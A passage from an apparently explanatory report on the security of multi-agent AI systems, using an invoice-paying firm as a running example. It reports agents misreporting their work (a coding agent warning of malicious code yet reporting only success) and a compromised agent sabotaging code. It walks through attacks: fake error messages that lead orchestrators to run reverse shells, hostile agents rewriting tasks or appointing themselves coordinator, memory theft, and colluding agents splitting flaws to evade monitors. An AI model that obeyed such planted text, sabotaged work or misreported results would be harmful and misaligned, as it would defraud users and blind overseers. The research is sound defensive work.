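Hagag and colleagues and the Microsoft researchers both found that an agent given only small steps is a poor judge of whether to refuse, and Ding and colleagues' change of wording is the best evidence that the steps themselves are part of the cause. Neither comparison shows that central or distributed control is generally better against a malicious user. Two decentralised designs differed by almost 50 percentage points on RedCode, and the star was the worst team on the browser tasks but the best on the code tasks. The model mattered more than how the agents were organised, at least while some agent could read the whole request. In the same four-specialist browser star, Qwen3-VL completed 37% of the harmful tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 3%.

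A firm with an orchestrator could therefore keep the orchestrator and have it forward the clerk's request, word for word, to every agent that does part of the job. This conflicts with the earlier advice to tell the payment agent as little as possible, which protects the agent from instructions hidden in an invoice but also keeps it from noticing that the clerk's request is harmful. The firm can get some of both benefits by forwarding the clerk's request but not the text of the invoice, though none of the experiments tested that combination.

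Forwarding the request will not catch a clerk who spreads his fraud over a week of innocent-looking requests. A better safeguard is for the firm's payment gateway to refuse the first payment to any new supplier until someone other than the clerk who added that supplier has approved it. That rule doesn't depend on how the clerk words his requests or which agents read them.

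## What one compromised agent can do under each arrangement

In the fraud examples, the clerk gave honest agents a dishonest request. When the attacker is an outsider, the clerk's requests are usually honest, so the attacker needs an agent that will work against them.

With an orchestrator, capturing the mail agent seems to gain an attacker little unless the orchestrator gives the payment agent a harmful order. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that planted text can often lead an orchestrator to give such an order even when every agent is honest.

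### How a false error redirects an orchestrator

Workers send an orchestrator both the content the user asked for, such as the text of a document, and metadata about how the work went, such as a report that a file would not open. The orchestrator relies on the metadata to decide which agent to call next. Both arrive as ordinary text, so an attacker can write a document that looks like metadata.

The attack that Triedman and colleagues call control-flow hijacking works like this:

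1. The user asks the system to open a file or web page that the attacker has prepared.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that can read files but cannot run programs.
3. The file contains text that imitates an error message. It claims that the file won't open in the usual way and names another step, such as running it as a program, that would solve the problem.
4. The reading agent reports this to the orchestrator as it would report a real error.
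5. The orchestrator looks for a way around the problem and passes the step to an agent that can run programs.
6. That agent runs the attacker's code.

The reading agent accurately reported what it found, and the agent that runs the code had good reason to trust an order from the orchestrator. The orchestrator has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

At the firm, an attached invoice might display a fake bank notice saying that the supplier's account must receive a small test payment before the invoice will open. The mail agent reports this as the reason it couldn't open the invoice, and the orchestrator asks the payment agent to send the payment. The gateway described earlier would block it because the approval agent never recorded such a payment. Without a gateway, the money would probably go out.

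The attack exploits the orchestrator's ability to try another approach when one fails. Developers can't simply tell the orchestrator to ignore errors, because that ability is much of what makes it useful.

### How often the hijacking worked

Triedman and colleagues attacked systems built with three open-source toolkits, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The attacker's code was usually a reverse shell, a short program that gives someone elsewhere control of the computer. An attack counted as successful if the system ran the code. For each model and arrangement, they combined two wordings of the user's request with three styles of false error and ran every combination ten times.

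AutoGen allows the closest comparison because it can run the same agents under three arrangements. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a ledger. Selector has an orchestrator that chooses the next agent but keeps no ledger. Round robin has no orchestrator and calls the agents in a fixed order. In the file attack, the user asks to see a file already on the computer. In the web attack, a web page leads the system to download and open a file.

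| Arrangement | File attack, GPT-4o | File attack, four-model average | Web attack, GPT-4o | Web attack, four-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 97% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Selector | 95% | 64% | 65% | 70% |
| Round robin | 87% | 58% | 73% | 77% |

The averages here come from the results for each model. The paper's own summary appears to have swapped the averages for the two attacks.

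Removing the orchestrator didn't help. In the round robin, the agent that runs code gets its turn regardless of what the others report, and it can see part of what they wrote. A list of permitted calls, such as the one ControlValve enforces, would therefore help only if it kept the code-running agent out of tasks that only require reading a document.

Results also depended heavily on how the attack was delivered. MetaGPT with GPT-4o ran the code in 8% of file attacks and 90% of web attacks, so a developer who tested only file attacks would have thought the system fairly safe. When a single web page held both the false error and the code, the AutoGen systems ran the code only about 20% of the time.

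Refusal training offered little protection. When a user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. In Magentic-One, the same model ran a reverse shell in 97% of file attacks. Three older styles of prompt injection, which give an agent orders instead of imitating an error, succeeded at most 1% of the time. A firm that tested its agents only with those older attacks could miss the vulnerability.

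A more capable orchestrator may make an attack more likely to succeed. In the file attack on CrewAI, systems with a GPT-4o orchestrator ran the attacker's code about 70% of the time, whichever model powered the workers. With a GPT-4o-mini orchestrator, they ran it 30% or 48% of the time, depending on the workers' model. Triedman and colleagues suggest that stronger orchestrators carry out multi-step tasks more reliably, including an attacker's. The web attack showed no such clear pattern.

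CrewAI can also store personal information about the user, so the researchers tested whether it could be stolen. The planted text contained instructions to assemble a profile of the user, then download a program and use it to send the profile to the attacker. With GPT-4o throughout, this worked in 37% of file attacks and 27% of web attacks. The theft doesn't require control of the user's computer, so running the agents in a sealed environment doesn't prevent it if the information is in there too.

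Sometimes an agent recognised the danger and the attack went ahead anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the malicious program but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file agent wrote some and added a note that nobody should run it, but the next agent did. In Microsoft's tests of harmful requests, too, one agent's refusal did not stop the system.

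These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much harder to fool. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' later tests of hierarchies, GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction without extra protection, although those attacks were different. The percentages above therefore probably overstate the danger to a system built today. The mechanism remains a concern because orchestrators still have to act on their workers' reports.

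### A hostile agent in a hop-by-hop run

In a hop-by-hop system, which has no orchestrator to redirect, a compromised agent can still change the task before passing it on. Laws and colleagues tested 13 such attacks on AgentNet, with one agent hostile from the start.

Their tasks came from HiddenBench, which splits the facts needed to answer a question among several agents so that none can answer alone. Teams of four practised on 20 tasks and then attempted 20 new ones, five times each. For every attempt, the researchers picked one agent at random to be hostile. Without an attacker, teams running GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91% of the questions correctly, and teams running Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, answered 38% correctly.

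The hostile agent could affect only tasks that reached it. A normal GPT-6.1 Sol run took about three steps among the four agents, and around 70% of runs reached the attacker. The published attack success rates count only those runs and measure how often the team gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without an attacker.

One attack on integrity, meaning the correctness of the result, rewrote the user's question, so every later agent worked honestly on the wrong one. It succeeded in 100% of the runs that reached the attacker, and an honest agent could end up delivering the wrong answer. At the firm, the mail agent could replace the clerk's request to pay Acme Paper with a request to pay someone else. Forwarding the clerk's own words to every agent can help the agents recognise a harmful request, but only if nobody along the way can alter those words.

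The table shows all five integrity attacks. The middle column multiplies the success rate by the share of runs that reached the attacker.

| Attack | GPT-6.1 Sol, runs reaching the attacker | GPT-6.1 Sol, all runs | Qwen3.8-27B, runs reaching the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a wrong answer directly | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Tell an honest agent to return a wrong answer | 86% | 63% | 91% |
| Pass on a false intermediate result | 46% | 33% | 86% |
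| Rewrite the user's task | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| Tamper with the record of completed work | 43% | 32% | 56% |

The less reliable attacks are harder to notice. Returning a wrong answer directly cut the average run to 40% of its normal length, which might alert the user, while passing on a false result left it at 90%. Some of Qwen's higher figures may reflect ordinary mistakes, since a model that usually gets these questions wrong could fail on a second attempt even without an attacker.

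An attack on availability tries to make the system slow or expensive. One way is to pad the task with a large amount of text that every later agent has to read. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this multiplied the input tokens by 7.7 in runs that reached the attacker, from about 24,000 to about 190,000. If the other runs cost the usual amount, the average input cost across all runs rose to about 5.6 times normal. The agents wrote slightly less than usual, and the runs took only 1.3 times as long. Accuracy fell from 91% to 84%.

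The hostile agent attacked confidentiality by asking an honest one for its memories of similar past tasks. Laws and colleagues scored how much the wording of the reply overlapped with the real memories. By this measure, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked 94% of the relevant memories and Qwen leaked 55%, mainly because Qwen refused more often. The score covers only the few memories an agent had retrieved for the task at hand, not everything it had stored, but the attacker could repeat the request on other tasks. Asking every agent in turn worked almost as well, with 93% leakage and normal accuracy.

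For the firm, those memories could include past invoices, with suppliers' names and account numbers. An honest agent has little reason to withhold them, because agents in this design are supposed to share what they know. By contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol revealed only 1% of its operating instructions. Laws and colleagues attribute this to training against disclosing them. Developers might be able to train models to protect their memories too, but the models would have to distinguish other agents' legitimate questions from attempts to steal data.

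These experiments did not test an orchestrated system for comparison. The 100% success rate shows how much power a hop-by-hop agent has over the tasks that reach it, but a compromised orchestrator would have at least as much power over every task. The results also can't be compared with those of Triedman and colleagues, whose attacker controlled only a document.

### The agent that appoints itself coordinator

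Another of the 13 attacks turns the distributed system into a centralised one. The hostile agent edits the user's task to name itself as the coordinator, require every agent to send work back to it, and let only it decide when to return a result. The other agents comply because they cannot tell that the user didn't write this.

Teams running GPT-6.1 Sol then took 12.3 times as many steps as usual, or about 36 instead of three. Their runs lasted 2.7 times as long, and the agents read 5.8 times as many tokens. Accuracy fell to 79%. With Qwen, runs lasted 3.2 times as long, the largest slowdown from any of the attacks.

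Laws and colleagues designed this attack to waste time and money, so they didn't test what else the attacker could do as coordinator. An agent that sees all the work and chooses when to finish could also change the answer or collect everyone's contributions. It would have the power that supporters of distributed control don't want any single agent to have, with the added problem that nobody chose it as coordinator.

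The weakness is that each agent passes along its own version of the user's request. If the clerk signed the request cryptographically, as in the trace protocol that Laws and colleagues propose, the next agent could detect the change. In an orchestrated system, a developer can also reduce the risk by configuring each worker to take orders only from the official coordinator. Neither measure prevents a hostile agent from lying about its own work.

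Laws and colleagues expect systems that plan by negotiation or voting to resist this kind of takeover better, because no single agent controls how the group divides the task. They did not test this expectation.

### False entries on a shared board

On a shared board, a hostile agent can reach every other agent directly, because they all read what it posts. Laws and colleagues report that such boards are open to several classes of attack, citing *Terrarium*, a 2025 framework by Nakamura and colleagues for studying them.

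A board's rules determine what one hostile agent can do. DeLM's log is add-only, so a hostile agent could not erase the ledger agent's report, but it could post a false one. It might also record a sound approach as a failure, which would discourage other agents from trying it, or claim a task and never finish it. DeLM allows each agent only one unfinished claim, so the hostile agent could not block the whole queue this way.

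An attacker who controls the board itself can do more. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for testing attacks and defences on groups of agents. The framework can simulate a poisoned shared memory in which the attacker's entries reach only chosen agents, or replace what those agents would have read. The approval agent and the payment agent could then see different versions of the same invoice, each acting as though everyone saw the same board. The paper's published tests did not include this attack, so it reports no success rate.

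### The same attacks on three arrangements

TAMAS, the set of tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, allows a direct comparison between arrangements. Each test gives four specialised agents a job in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. A legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The researchers ran the same 300 attack tasks with ten language models under three AutoGen arrangements:

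- **Magentic-One**, with a central orchestrator.
- **Round robin**, with a fixed order.
- **Swarm**, in which the agent that has just acted chooses the next one. This is the closest of the three to hop-by-hop delegation, although every Swarm agent can see the whole conversation.

To compromise an agent, they added instructions telling it to give false, useless or inconsistent output. They counted the attack as successful if the team produced a misleading result or failed at its task. They counted an attack with planted text as successful if the team used a harmful tool named in the text. The table averages the results over the ten models. Its last row shows the share of necessary tools the teams used when nobody attacked them, as a measure of how much of the required work they did.

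| Test | Magentic-One | Round robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Text planted in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Two colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Two agents contradicting each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Ordinary work completed | 46% | 49% | 39% |

One compromised agent did about the same damage in all three arrangements. The three-point differences are too small to mean much, given 50 attacks per model in each arrangement. The teams almost never refused to continue, and most of the unsuccessful attacks failed without any agent objecting.

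The figures for compromised agents need some caution, because a task that failed for ordinary reasons could count as a successful attack, and these teams left about half of their ordinary work undone. GPT-4o scored the outcomes, and on a sample that people also labelled, its F1 score (a standard accuracy measure) against their labels was 80% for compromised agents and 100% for planted text.

The orchestrator roughly halved the success rate of planted text. With GPT-4o, Magentic-One carried out only 8% of the planted instructions, compared with 50% for the round robin and 38% for Swarm. Poor general performance doesn't explain this, because Magentic-One also completed 79% of its ordinary work, compared with 49% and 44%. One plausible reason is that the orchestrator forms its own plan and chooses every step, so an instruction in a tool's output takes effect only if it changes the orchestrator's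 decisions. In Swarm, the instruction goes directly into the conversation that every agent reads.

Triedman and colleagues found that the orchestrator had a much smaller advantage when they targeted its decision. Their false errors succeeded against Magentic-One as often as against the round robin in the file attack, and ten points less often in the web attack. An orchestrator therefore seems to filter out crude planted orders fairly well, but gives much less protection against text that looks like a problem it must solve.

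Colluding agents rarely achieved their full goal because TAMAS required both of them to use a harmful tool. At least one agent used such a tool in about a third of the round-robin runs and a fifth of the others. At the firm, one agent would be enough to cause harm if its tool could send money.

Kavathekar and colleagues also told hostile agents to persuade the other agents instead of acting themselves. Persuasion failed with every model and arrangement, and the researchers left it out of their main results. Agents that ignored persuasion still accepted false reports, perhaps because a report contains no argument to dispute.

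Another comparison, in CrewAI, was between an orchestrator and a fixed sequence. Across all six kinds of attack, the orchestrator scored 37.1 out of 100 for safety and the sequence scored 36.0. Systems score higher for refusing an attack and lower for carrying it out. Llama 3.1 8B refused so often in the sequence that it raised the sequence's average considerably. Without that model, the orchestrator scored 30.5 and the sequence 26.7, and the orchestrator did better with all six remaining models. The advantage is modest, and the scores cover attacks by malicious users as well as by compromised agents.

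Kavathekar and colleagues call an orchestrator a single point of failure, but in their tests they compromised the specialists. The similar results for one compromised agent therefore apply to a specialist under an orchestrator, and a compromised orchestrator would probably do more damage.

### A saboteur on a coding team

Systems built on newer models are still vulnerable. In one of the ORBIT tests, agents running GPT-5.4 worked under an orchestrator to fix several problems in the same software project. One compromised agent secretly added security flaws or sabotaged the other agents' work. The attack succeeded in 72% of 50 runs. The team fixed 56.0% of its assigned problems with the compromised agent present and 55.5% without it, so its fix rate would not have revealed the attack.

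Hagag and colleagues then tried four defences, each on the same 50 tasks:

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| A security warning in every agent's instructions | 64% | 40% |
| A monitor that judges each action separately | 12% | 30% |
| A guardian that also reads the agent's earlier messages | 12% | 34% |
| A separate model that summarises untrusted material | 48% | 24% |

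The monitor was GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model than the one it watched. It did well against a single saboteur because a line of code that opens a security hole can look suspicious by itself. It didn't help against two colluding agents, which split the flaw so that neither contribution looked harmful. The guardian kept a history of each agent but failed in the same way.

The monitor also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, though the agents usually found another way and finished about as much work as without the monitor. Making the monitor less sensitive nearly eliminated these mistakes but let the single saboteur succeed 30% of the time. All the attacks followed fixed templates, so an attacker who studied the monitor might do better.

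We can't tell from these tests whether a mesh would have held up better, because the researchers tested the saboteur only in a star. They did vary the topology when testing malicious users. Qwen3-235B completed 36% of harmful browser requests in a star and 22% in a mesh, while GPT-5.4 completed 3% in a star and none in a mesh. This resembles the browser results in their earlier work.

Hagag and colleagues also varied the topology in a collusion game, where agents share out software jobs and some secretly cooperate to gain more than the rest. Collusion brought no measurable advantage in any topology, and with GPT-5.4 the colluders earned less than the honest agents in all three. The game therefore gives no reason to prefer one topology, and they draw no conclusion from it. Among these studies, only TAMAS compares the effect of one compromised agent across arrangements, and it used older models.

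### What an attacker must capture at the firm

The experiments suggest how useful each of the firm's agents would be to an attacker. The table assumes that there is no gateway and that the agents accept one another's reports.

| Captured agent | With an orchestrator | With hop-by-hop delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Can falsify an invoice or send the orchestrator a false error | Can also rewrite the clerk's request and send it straight to the payment agent |
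| Ledger agent | Can report a match that doesn't exist | Can also change the mail agent's report and skip the approval agent |
| Approval agent | Can approve a fraudulent payment | Can also change the account number before passing the task on |
| Payment agent | Can send money directly | Can send money directly |
| Orchestrator | Can order payments without approval and mislead every other agent | Doesn't exist, unless another agent appoints itself |

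With an orchestrator, a compromised mail or ledger agent can only misreport its own work. It could still cause a fraudulent payment, but the false report would have to pass the approval step. In the hop-by-hop system, either agent could skip that step. But the orchestrator is an additional agent that, if compromised, could skip approval for every invoice.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how hard the orchestrator is to capture. Suppose the attacker wants to send a payment without honest approval. With an orchestrator, capturing the approval agent, the payment agent or the orchestrator would be enough. With hop-by-hop delegation, any of the four agents would do. Let *p* be the yearly chance that the attacker captures any particular worker and *q* the chance for the orchestrator. If the captures are independent, the chances of success are:

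with an orchestrator: 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)²

hop-by-hop: 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

If *p* and *q* are both 2% (invented numbers), the orchestrated system has a 5.9% chance of failing and the hop-by-hop system 7.8%. With *p* still at 2%, the two risks are equal when *q* is about 4%, and the orchestrated system's risk rises to 13.6% when *q* is 10%. The orchestrator therefore reduces the risk of failure only if capturing it is less likely than capturing at least one of the two workers it confines.

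The real chances are unlikely to be independent, because text that gets past the mail agent can then influence the orchestrator. The results for planted text in TAMAS suggest that attacks often fail at this second step, while the hijacking results suggest that a well-written false error gets through. The firm can reduce *q* by having the mail agent return only fixed fields, such as the supplier, amount and account number, and a short list of error codes. Similar restrictions on messages would help in a hop-by-hop system, but every agent there also needs freedom to describe the remaining work.

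A gateway that blocks unapproved payments before they reach the bank matters more than the choice of arrangement. Under either arrangement, the attacker then has to compromise the approval agent or deceive it. The approval agent is harder to deceive if it looks up the order and the supplier's account number itself instead of relying on what other agents report.

The gateway does not protect the agents' memories or limit their running costs, so the orchestrator keeps an advantage in both areas. Under an orchestrator, a compromised ledger agent cannot directly ask the payment agent about past transfers, while in the hop-by-hop system it can ask any agent it can contact. The firm would need separate limits on which memories each agent may share and how many tokens each invoice may use.

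## Whether faults and planted instructions spread or are caught

Honest agents also make mistakes, which can spread through the same connections as an attacker's lies. If the ledger agent misreads an amount, the approval agent may approve it and the payment agent may pay it. How far the damage spreads depends partly on its source. A second look may catch an honest error that happens once, but correcting one error from a persistently faulty agent achieves little because the agent will make more. A self-copying instruction is planted text that contains an instruction to pass it on, so it can reach agents that never saw the original document.

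### Errors with and without a check

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint that compares groups of agents with networks of genes, gives a simple formula for honest errors. Suppose the firm wants a month-end statement of everything it owes and divides its suppliers among five ledger agents. The statement is wrong if any of the five makes a mistake that nobody catches. If each of *n* agents errs with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, then:

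failure without a check = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Now suppose a hub reads all the results before combining them and catches each error with probability *d*. An error then survives only if an agent makes it and the hub misses it:

failure with a check = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

If each ledger agent errs 10% of the time and the hub catches 75% of errors, the statement is wrong 41% of the time without the hub and 12% of the time with it.

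This assumes that the hub makes no mistakes of its own. A real orchestrator might leave out one agent's total or add the totals up wrongly. If it spoils the statement with probability *h*, the formula becomes:

failure with a fallible hub = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

When *h* is 10%, the statement is wrong 21% of the time, which is still much better than 41%. The advantage disappears when *h* reaches about 33%.

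That margin shrinks as the workers improve. If each ledger agent errs 2% of the time, the unchecked statement is wrong 10% of the time, and a hub that spoils more than 7% of statements raises the error rate. A firm that upgrades its workers but keeps an old orchestrator could find that the hub adds more errors than it catches.

The hub may also share the workers' weaknesses, as voters built on the same model do. Suppose it misses half of their errors because it would have made the same ones, and catches 75% of the rest. Then *d* falls to 37.5%, and the statement is wrong 28% of the time even if the hub adds no mistakes.

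The formula applies whether or not the checker is in charge. If two fellow ledger agents each caught half of the errors, independently of each other, they would together catch 75%, the same as the hub. The formula is therefore a reason to have someone check the work, which an orchestrator may or may not do.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. This widely quoted measurement seems to favour central control more directly, but it doesn't mean that a team without an orchestrator fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

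The researchers, from Google and MIT, ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget for each arrangement. No attacker was involved. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** Three agents work without communicating, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three workers and combines their results.
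- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate one another for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send one another some messages.

The revised paper separates two measures of error amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Trace-level amplification, which the well-known figures report, estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the execution traces.

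| Measure | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Task-level amplification | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Trace-level amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The task-level figures here are calculated from the completion rates. In the paper's text, they are about 1.1 to 1.3, which fits only the independent teams. A task-level figure of 17.2 would be impossible, because the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks and a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

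Banu cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 as consistent with the formula above, but describes them as task-level ratios and warns readers not to use them as direct estimates. Under that formula, a team of three can fail at most three times as often as one agent.

The trace-level figures are also hard to interpret. Independent teams have by far the highest figure, yet Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in them, because their agents never coordinate. That also makes these teams a poor stand-in for distributed control. It is fairer to compare decentralised teams, at 7.8, with centralised teams, at 4.4. Despite their higher figure, the decentralised teams completed slightly more tasks.

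The types of mistake tell us more about how checking works. These are the error rates for three of the arrangements:

| Type of error | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numerical errors that build up | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out facts already established | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

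An orchestrator caught somewhat more than peers, but peers caught most of what it did. Whether a team's agents check one another's work at all makes a bigger difference.

The arrangement that completed the most tasks varied with the type of work. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, centralised teams completed 63.1% of tasks, decentralised teams 60.9% and the single agent 34.9%. On a Minecraft crafting test, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent completed 56.8%, decentralised teams 33.2% and centralised teams 28.2%. Paying one invoice is also a short series of dependent steps. If the firm were concerned only about accidental errors, it might do best with one agent and a program to check its sums. However, that agent would both read strangers' emails and control the bank account.

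### One agent that keeps getting things wrong

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found an advantage for hierarchy in an early study of persistently faulty agents, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They introduced mistakes into agents' work in six existing systems. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures, a line of agents and a flat group.

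In their hierarchy, though, the subordinates could also talk to one another, so the result doesn't show that a pure star is best. The study compared only six systems across three structures, so other differences between the systems could also explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues corrected many of the errors by letting agents challenge one another's output or by adding an inspector to review messages. Developers can add either defense to a system with or without an orchestrator.

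Later tests show less benefit from hierarchy. In the Wikipedia experiment by Laws and Nita-Rotaru, one faulty agent ruined AgentNet's accuracy but did little harm to Magentic-One or PANDA's mesh, which has no orchestrator. In TAMAS, a compromised specialist did about as much damage with an orchestrator as without one.

At the firm, a faulty ledger agent might report a match for every invoice. A program could test it by occasionally sending it an invoice known to be wrong. After a few wrong answers, the firm would know that the agent itself was faulty, not just one of its results.

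### How a false claim spreads

Agents may also repeat a mistake until it looks well established. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as the spread of a disease. An agent counts as infected if its output states a false claim or depends on it. In each round:

1. An infected agent drops the claim with probability δ.
2. Each infected agent passes the claim to each agent that reads its output with probability β.
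3. An uninfected agent becomes infected if at least one of these attempts succeeds.

If *s* is the chance that an agent is infected now, its chance in the next round is:

(1 − δ)*s* + (1 − *s*)[1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)…]

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the infection chances of the agents whose output it reads. The product is the chance that none of them passes on the claim.

Suppose the firm's four agents form a mesh and the ledger agent starts with the false claim that Acme Paper has changed banks. Xie and colleagues' mesh data fit a transmission rate of β = 0.37 and a recovery rate of δ = 0.025. At those rates, each of the other agents has a 37% chance of repeating the claim after one round, 69% after two and 87% after three. The claim spreads this way because each agent receives it from several others, even though no single agent is especially persuasive.

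The model also gives a condition for a small error to grow at first:

βρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius, a number calculated from the pattern of connections. It is 3 for a four-agent mesh and 2 for an orchestrator exchanging messages with four workers. For those two patterns, the fitted rates put βρ above 1, while δ is at most 0.025. Agents in these experiments almost never dropped a false claim on their own, so the condition was easily met.

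The condition is less informative for a strict one-way chain, where ρ is zero. The claim can't circulate and grow in such a chain, but it can still reach every agent if each passes it to the next, and in the experiments it infected 92% of agents in a chain. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic rather than a calibrated prediction.

### Why the starting point matters

Xie and colleagues tested six systems by putting an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of them, the error spread to every agent, even in some systems that had a reviewer. These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary mistake, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions.

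In the LangGraph and CrewAI systems, which each had an orchestrator, a false claim that started with the orchestrator infected every agent. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The model's single β describes this poorly, because the orchestrators were much less likely to accept claims from workers than workers were to accept claims from them.

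At the firm, an orchestrator might therefore stop the ledger agent's mistake from reaching the other agents but spread its own mistake to all of them. This is the same trade-off that *h* represents in the earlier formula. The firm should spend most of its checking effort on what the orchestrator sends out.

How someone presents a false claim also matters. Xie and colleagues acted as an attacker who could insert one message but not change the agents' hidden instructions. They tried stating the claim plainly, presenting it as company policy, and presenting it as an urgent security fix. They counted an attack as successful if the claim affected the final result. Plain claims rarely succeeded, although they did so 46.7% of the time on MetaGPT's maths and logic tasks. The table shows the range of success rates for the other two versions across three sets of tasks.

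| System | Arrangement | Presented as policy | Presented as a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 32–52% | 33–47% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 98–100% |

The two stars gave very different results, so having an orchestrator doesn't explain CrewAI's resistance. The attacker targeted the most influential positions, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the average effect of a bad message. Still, they show why testing a system with obviously false statements is not enough. A real attacker will say something plausible, such as a fraudster claiming that the finance director has approved the firm's switch to a new bank account.

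### Checking claims on the way

Xie and colleagues' defence is software that intercepts every message between agents. It uses language models for some of its judgements, so it isn't as simple as the firm's payment gateway. It works like this:

1. It divides the message into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through those that follow from the record and blocks those that contradict it.
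3. It marks the remaining claims as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it either forwards them with a warning or checks them against outside evidence.
4. If it blocks a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the reason and asks for a correction. After a limited number of failed attempts, it removes the claim.

The "speed" setting forwards uncertain claims without checking them. "Balanced" checks only those from influential agents, such as the one that makes the final decision, and "strict" checks them all. The researchers tested one chain, one mesh and one star, and compared their defence with three others. The averages below include all three ways of presenting the false claim.

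| Defence | Result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard on the order of calls | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim checking, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

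AGrail and the call guard that Xie and colleagues based on ControlValve kept the false claim out of most results, but largely by stopping the system from producing anything useful. The call guard was poorly suited to this attack because a false claim doesn't have to change the order of calls.

The speed setting seems to offer the best balance between usable results and token use. Going from speed to strict raises the share of usable results by five percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens. When agents pay invoices, however, even one successful fraud in ten attempts could be too many, and the speed setting did worse than its average against some attacks. In LangGraph, it kept out only 58.3% of claims presented as policy.

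Blocking was essential. In a separate test of the strict setting, Xie and colleagues removed the step that blocks claims and sends them back. The system then avoided the false claim in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, despite using almost five times as many tokens. The firm's monitor would have the same problem if it only logged warnings while payments continued.

The defence also needs accurate information to check claims against, and Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for this in their tests. The firm could use its supplier register and order records, but these can't confirm everything a supplier might write in an email. An attacker who studied the system might also word a claim so that the records neither support nor contradict it.

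The software worked better in the mesh than in the star, so it doesn't depend on an orchestrator. But because it reads every message and keeps the list of confirmed claims, it becomes a central component itself. If an attacker could add a false entry to that list, the software would help spread it.

### Do stronger models agree too easily?

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models are less likely to catch each other's mistakes. It claims that they produce more convincing explanations, so later agents defer to earlier ones and an early mistake is harder to reverse. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow those who went before them instead of using their own judgement.

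In a test on 5,760 invented loan applications, four agents acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate gave their opinions on each application one after another. Each could read the earlier opinions, and the last agent decided. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors.

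The order of the agents affected their decisions. This is stronger evidence of a cascade than their near-total agreement, because good judges who see the same application should often agree. Llama 70B approved between 71.5% and 93.2% of the same applications, depending on the order. At least a fifth of the applicants would therefore have received a different decision under a different order, so the later agents were not correcting for who had spoken first.

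But the same experiment contradicts the broader claim that larger models make these problems worse:

| Model | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 24 orders | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 24 orders | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 8 orders | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 points |

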